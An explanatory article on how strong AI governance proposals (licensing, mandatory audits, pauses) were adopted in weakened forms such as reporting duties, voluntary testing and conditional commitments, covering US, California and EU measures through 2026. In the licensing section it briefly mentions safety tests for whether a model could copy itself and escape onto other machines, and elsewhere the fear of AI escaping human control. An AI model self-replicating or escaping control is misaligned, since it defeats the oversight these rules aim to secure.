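# Strong AI governance proposals adopted in weakened form

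## What does it mean for an AI governance proposal to be diluted?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company policies that guide how people build and release artificial intelligence. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers, legislators and some AI executives made several demanding proposals for governing the most capable systems, which governments and companies adopted mostly in weakened form. Proposals for licenses became reporting requirements, mandatory audits became voluntary testing, and calls for a pause became company policies with conditions attached.

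*Diluted adoption* means adopting a proposal with one or more of its binding elements removed or weakened. People who want strong rules disagree about whether to welcome it. Some fear entrenchment, where a weak measure makes a stronger one less likely, while others hope for ratcheting, where it makes a stronger one more likely. Testing either claim requires first deciding what counts as dilution and what to compare the weak measure with.

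### Who makes the rules

AI companies write many of the rules themselves. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. US state laws usually set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. Many of these companies publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Developers can rewrite their own frameworks, but lawmakers have begun to attach legal obligations to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU AI Office. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is not yet clear what would count as a violation.

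Governments differ in how much of their AI policy is binding. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compared the policies of seven countries and the EU in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. The EU has a binding act. Japan's 2025 law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so the federal government relies mostly on executive orders, existing agency powers and voluntary standards, and the states have written many of the binding rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

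That split makes *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, important. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes in its comparison of the state laws that preemption generally takes an act of Congress. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft that would displace state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal law can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. States can also preempt local rules, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed such preemption among the late changes to SB 53.

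Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models and examine developers' safety claims, and a few governments run their own testing institutes. These evaluators don't make rules, but if nobody checks whether a company follows a rule, compliance depends on the company's good faith.

### The three strong ideas

*Licensing* means that a company may not train or release a model without prior permission from an authority. Airlines, power plants, drug makers and banks already face similar requirements. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed case for the idea, distinguishes two versions. Under a deployment license, the developer needs permission to release a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. A development license applies earlier, before or during training, on the grounds that thieves can steal an unreleased model and that companies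 use models internally long before releasing them. Licensing differs from ordinary enforcement, in which a regulator penalizes a company after it has broken a rule, and from *reporting*, which requires a company to tell an authority or the public something but not to get permission.

An *independent audit* is a required check by an outside party of whether a developer meets a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors go beyond testing the finished model and verify the company's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Currently, developers that allow outside evaluation usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they have a large say in the timing, the scope and what the evaluator may publish.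 *Voluntary testing* by outsiders can be technically excellent, but the developer chooses whether to allow it and may end it.

A *pause* is a halt to the training or release of models above some level of capability. Some proposals set a fixed number of months, while others keep the halt in place until developers can show that the next generation is safe. A pause is less selective than a license because it stops even developers that would meet the license's standard. The diluted version is the *conditional pause commitment*, a developer's promise to stop training or release if stated dangers appear before adequate safeguards exist.

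### Six places where a rule can weaken

*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) breaks a regulation into components that include the actor who bears the duty, the action, how strongly the rule compels it, the conditions under which the rule applies, and the consequence of a violation, called the "or else". *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which is about international agreements, identifies another element, delegation, which is the authority of a third party to interpret and apply the rule. Combining these elements and adapting them to AI gives six features.

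A proposal can be diluted by making its rules less binding or by changing what they require. "Must" can become "should" or, less noticeably, a duty to do something can become a duty to state whether one does it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. A July 2025 version of SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they had that ability, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "a disclosure requirement only".

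The next feature is the trigger, the event that sets off the duty, such as a computing threshold, a test result or an accident. Raising a computing threshold exempts more models. Drafters can also change who verifies compliance, whether an inspector with access to the records or the company itself, and what follows a breach, which can range from withdrawal of the model to brief bad publicity. Coverage can shrink too, for instance to companies above a certain revenue. The last feature is the start date. A duty that begins in five years misses the many models that developers release before then.

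The table compares the typical form of a license, a reporting duty and a voluntary promise.

| Feature | Licensing | Reporting | Voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | Yes: no release without permission | Yes, but only to tell; the release goes ahead | No |
| What triggers it? | A plan to train or release a model above a threshold | A release, an incident or a regular deadline | Whatever the developer wrote down, often a test result |
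| Who verifies? | An authority, beforehand | An authority, afterwards, if it looks | The developer, or a tester it invites |
| What follows a breach? | The model stays off the market | Usually a fine | Criticism |
| Whom does it cover? | Every developer above the threshold | Often only the largest developers | Those that volunteer |
| When does it start? | On a legal date, before the first covered release | On a legal date | When the developer likes, and it can end the same way |

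Real measures combine features from different columns. California fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which attaches a legal penalty to a standard the developer chose. Abbott and colleagues stress that their dimensions vary independently and by degree. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. Drafters can also keep a binding word and weaken it with a qualifier. The UN climate convention obliges its parties to act on greenhouse gases, but only after they have considered their own development priorities and circumstances.

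The content of a document is therefore a poor guide to its strength. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. An audit law and a voluntary testing agreement might describe the same tests, and a reader would have to look at the other features to see that one of them is optional.

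### Four things that resemble dilution

Suppose a bill would require companies to obtain a license from a national AI office before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to withdraw any such model released without one. The proposal is diluted if parliament passes the bill but replaces the license with a notice that the company sends a week before release.

Rejection is simpler than dilution. If parliament votes a bill down and puts nothing in its place, there is no weaker measure to assess. If the ministry then persuades companies to sign a code with the same safety standards, this is no longer a simple rejection, because the companies have promised to follow part of the proposal.

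In a case of later repeal, parliament passes the whole bill, the office issues licenses for two years, and then a new government repeals the law. The country did adopt the strong version. A weak measure can also be repealed, and a history of AI rules has to treat the compromise and the repeal as separate events, since the reasons for one may have little to do with the reasons for the other.

Introducing a proposal in phases does not change its final strength. For example, a parliament might require licenses of the largest developers this year and of all others in two years, with both dates in the text. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. A later regulation revised the schedule for several of the duties on high-risk systems. Such revisions are harder to classify, because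 the duty stays in the law but the delay weakens one of the six features. Repeated postponements dilute the proposal, but a single one that holds is probably best understood as a slower phase-in.

In the fourth case, an amendment narrows the law to fix a defect without reducing protection. Suppose the invented threshold also covers a weather service whose model uses a vast amount of computing power but can only forecast the weather. If parliament exempts the service, the law covers less but nobody is less safe. A fair test of any such amendment is whether anyone can name a dangerous model or act that the old text covered and the new text doesn't. The test doesn't always settle the matter, because the parties may disagree about which models are dangerous, and lobbyists have an incentive to present a weakening amendment as a fix.

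### Diluted compared with what?

So far the original proposal has been a fixed point. In practice it is often the hardest thing to pin down.

A sponsor who expects to bargain has a motive to ask for more than they want. If the sponsor of the hypothetical bill wanted only audits and added licenses to have something to concede, an act with audits and no licenses would look much weaker than the bill even though the sponsor got everything they wanted. Outsiders seldom know whether a sponsor wanted a dropped provision or included it to bargain with.

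Opponents can also overstate how strong a bill is. Supporters of SB 1047 denied that it created licensing, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". Using the opponents' description as the baseline makes SB 53 look like a greater weakening of SB 1047 than the two texts support. Other critics thought SB 1047 was already too weak. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* called it "watered-down" and warned that lawmakers might assume it had dealt with the problem.

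Different people may also propose the same idea in different forms. *Certified Safe* (2024) collects several American calls for licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that the company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing requirements. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, wanted guarantees of security before deployment. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licenses that depended on risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting, with a regulator that could audit applicants. A law that required testing without audits would fall short of the senators' plan but might come close to what Altman supported.

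*Frontier AI Regulation* reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that requiring licenses for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also recommends disclosure and reporting in their own right, so that regulators understand what they are regulating. A reporting duty in 2023 was therefore part of what the proposal's supporters had asked for. If governments diluted the proposal, they did so later, in how they responded as the models grew more dangerous.

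A single bill can have several versions that could serve as the original. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, SB 53 was strongest in July 2025, partway through the legislature, and amendments weakened it in August and September. Comparing the first draft with the signed law would miss some of what legislators added and then removed. The only way to avoid this is to name the version used as the baseline and compare it with the law clause by clause.

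### Three baselines

A *baseline* is what people compare a diluted measure with. The three common baselines are no measure at all, the original proposal, and what the risk requires, but people rarely say which one they are using.

Researchers on environmental treaties worked out the logic of the first and the last some time ago. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, discuss a score built from three quantities: the outcome with no agreement (NR), the actual performance under the agreement (AP) and the best outcome that the parties could have reached together (CO). The score is

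effectiveness = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

An agreement's effectiveness score is 0 if it changed nothing and 1 if it achieved everything possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 frontier models would undergo serious outside testing before release if there were no law. The original bill would have raised this to 80, the diluted law raises it to 40, and addressing the risk would require testing all 100. The diluted law doubles the amount of testing compared with no law. It delivers a third of the gain that the original bill promised (20 models out of 60) and a quarter of the gain needed (20 out of 80), which gives it an effectiveness score of 0.25. An advocate can truthfully call the law a breakthrough, a disappointment or a failure, depending on which of these comparisons they use.

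SB 53 introduced disclosure duties that California had not imposed before, which is a gain over having no measure, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to assess in detail how such laws affect company practice or actual risk. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with the earlier bill SB 1047, which had contained limits on deployment, mandatory audits and a regulatory board. SB 53 has none of these. The analysis also compares SB 53 with a set of principles for managing catastrophic risk, which call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and finds that SB 53 offers only "disclosure of intentions".

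Comparing a weakened law with no measure means comparing it with what would have happened without the law, rather than with the year before it. Developers might have done some of the work anyway. The Assembly committee remarked in 2024 that the risk assessments in SB 1047 broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If a weak federal law bars states from setting stricter rules, the comparison must also include every state law that it displaces, and the federal law may leave people with less protection than they would have had without it.

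What the risk requires is the most contested of the three. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control may think only a halt would be enough, while someone who worries mainly about fraud and faulty code may think good reporting is sufficient. They will judge the same law very differently even if they agree on what it says.

Whether companies comply with a measure as written is a poor test of whether it was diluted. Hovi and colleagues advise against using a treaty's own obligations as the standard, because those obligations are themselves a product of the bargaining being judged. The same applies to AI laws. Companies can comply fully with a duty to publish a document in its first year, and a weaker duty is easier to meet.

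## How did proposals to license AI models become reporting duties?

President Biden imposed the reporting duty under existing powers, rather than through a weakened licensing bill. Congress had not acted on the licensing proposals of 2023, and Biden's powers let him demand information from AI companies but not withhold permission. President Trump revoked the duty in January 2025. By the summer of 2026, his officials were deciding when certain models could go on sale, under an order that disclaimed any licensing.

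### Three requests for a license

Sam Altman made the best-known licensing proposal when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He wanted a new federal agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. The standards would include tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other machines. Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to set, though perhaps not the best. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, wanted rules for risky uses of AI and no new agency.

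*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and others published that July, was less definite about who would grant permission, calling for a supervisory authority without settling which agency that should be. Its safety standards would require developers to assess a model's dangers, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the findings and monitor the model after release.

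Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework in September. It proposed that an independent oversight body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. This was broader than Altman's version, since GPT-4 was already on sale and a facial recognition company can be quite small. The senators described the license partly as a registration, in which a company would file information about its models, so their plan included a reporting duty.

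Congress did not vote on the framework. Mitt Romney and four other senators tried again in December 2024 with a frontier AI bill, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024) would have had a Commerce Department office review models, but it died in committee. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill for federal evaluation of frontier models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that they believed both parties wanted to tackle the highest-risk AI, while the White House was warning that heavy regulation would help China.

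### What Executive Order 14110 required

The federal response to the 2023 debate was the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30. A president cannot create a general licensing system for an industry without statutory authority. The order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the government require companies to answer questions about the country's industrial capacity. That power allowed Commerce to collect information but not to delay a model's release while officials reviewed it.

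The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping people with little expertise to make biological weapons. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the higher figure, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

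Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about

- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model, and whatever the company had done to make the model safer.

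Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, with their location and total power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so training a covered model on a cluster at the threshold would take about a month. The government therefore learned through the cluster rule who could train a covered model quickly, whether or not they had announced plans to.

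The order did not require models to meet a safety standard. If a company's red team had found that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company would have had to report the result, but it could have released the model immediately. The order kept a license's binding duty and early trigger, since it applied during training and even before it, but dropped the requirement to get permission.

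Commerce began demanding reports early in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would require companies to report covered training runs and clusters every quarter, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The order also told the department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the developer and cloud duties as the order's two principal sets of regulations, both small compared with what came later.

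President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, before Commerce had finished the rule. This ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months. Three days later, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the order and undo any actions that hindered American leadership in AI. The government's AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers. The California and New York laws use the same 10^26 figure as the order.

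The next president could easily revoke the reporting duty because it rested on an executive order, not a statute. A license created by executive order would have been just as easy to revoke and much easier to challenge in court, so the revocation does not prove that the reporting duty was too weak to last.

### Approval without a license

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, after months of argument inside the administration, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

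The order asked officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes a framework in which the director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Companies had a reason not to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that participants might gain closer cooperation on security but could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

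The text also barred any reading of it as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to commentary at Just Security, this disclaimer was legally unnecessary because the president could not have created such a requirement without statutory authority, and the courts would have blocked any attempt.

On June 12, Commerce used a different kind of existing statute to impose export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users of a publicly sold product were American. The models became available again on July 1.

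For two weeks, observers could see this as part of the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* took that view and doubted that officials were seriously worried about the model. Then, on June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the OpenAI case that the government's treatment of Anthropic was the start of a policy for the whole industry rather than a special case.

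Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress made the fullest argument that this was licensing in practice, first in an article for the center and then in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare. Conner argued that no single step created a license, but that together the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Both pieces give one person's view, but people with quite different politics agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the order an involuntary preapproval regime and cited the same two cases.

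The licensing label fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI held back a finished model until officials agreed to a wide release, as a deployment license would require. Anthropic had already released Fable, so the government's action there was closer to a product recall. Two cases in one month don't establish a rule that every developer must follow. But the threat is real, and a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks may act as if there were such a rule.

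### What a statute would add

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October Conner was still asking which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

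In June 2026, AI developers lacked three protections that federal law gives drug applicants. The drug statute lists the grounds on which the Food and Drug Administration may refuse a drug, gives the agency a nominal 180 days to decide or offer a hearing, and lets the applicant appeal to a federal court. By contrast, the 2018 law behind Commerce's export controls exempts decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, although a company can still raise constitutional claims.

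| | Executive Order 14110 | Practice in 2026 | Statutory license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a release? | No | Yes, at least for two companies | Yes |
| Are the criteria public? | Yes, the reporting thresholds | No | Yes, in the law or in regulations |
| Who decides? | Nobody; Commerce receives reports | Administration officials, case by case | A named agency |
| How long can it take? | No waiting period | No published limit | Normally a legal deadline |
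| Can a company appeal? | There is no refusal to appeal | No published route | Yes, usually to a court |
| Who can end it? | The next president | The same officials, at any time | Congress |

The 2026 practice is therefore stronger than the 2023 reporting duty in that the government can stop a release, but it is worse in most other respects. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, he said the government had dismissed the risks and hired none of the experts it needed, resulting in an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Axios' *AI+ Government* described a shadow policy of company-by-company interventions whose rules nobody had spelled out. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

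A developer that doesn't know what test its model must pass can't design for it or plan a launch around it, and can only try to stay on good terms with the officials in charge. The James Madison Institute argued that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that demands for safety could turn into demands about speech. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, described how officials in an election year could secretly approve the Republican National Committee for early access to a new model and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but it would be hard to find out because the framework is unpublished.

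### The Senate draft

In September 2026, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, over a law that would let the government block AI models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the terms, based on accounts from aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override some state laws. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary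 might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

If the government does nothing, a model stays in the lab under a license requirement but is released under a power to block. An understaffed agency is therefore a problem for the company under licensing and for the public under a blocking power. Officials also can't block a dangerous model unless they learn about it in time, so a blocking power needs the reporting and testing that the 2023 order had begun to require. Testing was the sticking point, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, and Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the tests.

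The talks had stalled by September 29, before anyone had published a text (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that any markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal had meanwhile been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, Cantwell released a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

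By December 4, attention had moved to other bills. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in Congress, not including the Cruz and Klobuchar draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from December 3, is a full licensing bill. It would require approval before an advanced model is released, and independent organizations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block models that looked unacceptably dangerous. The secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take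 effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic had also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, included this power in a wider plan in November.

None of these bills is close to passing. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

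### The case against licensing

Delay is the most obvious drawback. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and let Chinese competitors take the foreign market. OpenAI complied with the GPT-5.6 restrictions but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The delays so far were short: 19 days for Anthropic's models, and 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited launch and the reported clearance for a wide one. That is still a noticeable part of the time a frontier model leads its competitors, and a formal process with hearings could easily take longer.

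Supporters answer that Americans accept such delays for other dangerous products. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for mandatory vetting because the country has long regulated products that affect health and safety before they go on sale. Sexton concedes that AI-enabled catastrophes are still theoretical, but says the capabilities behind them are real, especially in hacking. The comparison with drugs and aircraft is imperfect because foreign competitors can offer Americans unapproved AI models over the internet, which they usually can't do with airliners. A license for American developers would do little about foreign models unless it also covered the sale of those models in the United States.

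Another objection is that licenses may protect the companies that already have them. When the head of OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, critics noted that his company could afford the lawyers and its future competitors might not. A high threshold addresses most of this concern. Commerce estimated that there were at most 15 companies above 10^26 operations, so a license at that level would probably have missed nearly every startup. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually takes in smaller developers. A threshold also doesn't prevent favoritism among large companies. An official with unpublished criteria can delay one company's model and let another's through, so the 2026 arrangement carries a greater risk of protecting incumbents than a statute would.

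Licensing may also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts are hostile to rules that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Center for American Progress asks for similar safeguards against abuse of power: mandatory disclosure of any restriction, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would make a license slower to use in an emergency, so the center would also allow temporary restrictions.

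The lack of measurable standards is the hardest objection to answer. A licensing authority needs criteria for approving a model, but nobody has a reliable test for several of the worst risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a proposed federal framework assumed evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors, none of which yet exist. The institute expects building them to take years. Even deciding which models to examine is difficult. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, calls the definition of a "covered frontier model" the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

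One reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. The authority would not need a finished test for every danger, because it could refuse any model whose developer failed to make a convincing case for its safety. But this gives officials a lot of discretion, which critics of the 2026 system object to. The other reply is to collect evidence first and license later. Regulators would use several years of test results and incident reports to write the standards, starting with the dangers that are easiest to measure. This is a respectable argument for reporting duties, and it is close to what *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended in 2023. It only works if developers keep reporting, and the order that required them to do so was revoked in January 2025.

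## How did mandatory audits become voluntary testing?

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups of researchers proposed independent audits to check whether developers' reports to regulators were true. Governments and companies adopted the part of the proposal that involves testing models. American and British government institutes now test many leading models before release, but they do so by agreement with the developers, and the agreements give the institutes no say over whether a model goes on sale.

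### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen unless safeguards block such requests. An outside tester with access to the finished model can try to get past the safeguards. An auditor would also check whether the company ran the tests it describes, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether a manager overruled anyone who objected. This requires internal records and interviews with staff. The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company by and enough independence to report bad findings. The findings then have to reach people outside the company, and bad ones have to carry consequences.

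AI developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and anything that would help criminals, but the same secrecy helps them evade scrutiny. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose lead author Miles Brundage also led *Frontier AI Auditing* six years later, suggested that an auditor could see the private material and tell everyone else whether a company's claims are true. The auditor could be a body with government powers to punish, an agency that audits other parts of government, a private firm, or the company's own staff if the company published the results. The paper acknowledged that techniques for auditing AI "have not yet been established", and it recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) pointed out that auditors also need standardized audit trails, because without them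 a company may never have kept the relevant records.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied what makes an auditor independent. They focused mainly on products such as hiring software and facial recognition, and compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, ranging from company accounts to nursing homes. Every scheme gave the auditor some access to confidential information. Wherever a company chose and paid its own third-party auditor, the auditor needed accreditation.

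There is good evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor affects the results of an audit. In a two-year randomized trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners tended to stop using emissions testing stations that failed their cars. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

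AI companies had already commissioned audits with these weaknesses. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired an auditor who reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. Raji and colleagues concluded that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from self-assessment if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and has few obligations afterwards. They preferred that a regulator choose the auditor or that a central fund pay for the audit. They also favored an oversight board to set the rules and a registry of the results.

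Proposals in 2023 applied the idea to frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed that third parties audit developers' risk assessments before deployment and review later updates before they took effect. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) called for at least six months of outside scrutiny before release, and longer as risks grew. By comparison, the June 2026 executive order offers the US government up to 30 days.

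Some of these proposals did not demand a legal mandate. The 2020 paper recommended a task force, and Raji and colleagues deliberately left open whether legislation or self-regulation should bring about their reforms. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed compulsory audits, and the senators' regulator could have audited license applicants. Making audits voluntary therefore weakened the 2023 proposals in particular. Excluding a company's records from the audit, or letting the company choose its examiner, weakened the earlier proposals as well.

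### The promises of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. How much outside testing they promised is unclear. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes "internal and external" red-teaming, while a summary on the legal news site JD Supra has "internal and/or external", which would let a company use only internal testers. PBS quoted the White House as saying that independent experts would carry out the testing "in part".

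A company could satisfy that wording by inviting a few experts of its choice for a week and deciding what to show them. The companies also promised to report flaws and risks publicly, so the public would get the developer's account of the results. They agreed to make sure products were safe before release, but each company judged its own products, and no penalty applied. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, which excluded everything already on sale.

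PBS reported that the commitments were an immediate step ahead of a longer push for legislation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

The British government made testing more official that November, when it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ten countries, the EU and most of the leading Western developers took part in a session on testing. The session resulted in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement with no legal force. In it, governments acknowledged an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment, in accordance with local law. In a press release,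 the UK government called this a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

The statement left most practical questions open, including who would choose the testers, what access they would get, and what would happen if a model did badly. Governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if it was safe to do so, but they didn't promise to tell the public. The statement's most concrete product was the UK AI Safety Institute, which the government told to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models.

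### Agreements with government institutes

The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI and housed in the federal standards agency NIST, signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A company that feared compulsory clearance would have had good reason to volunteer.

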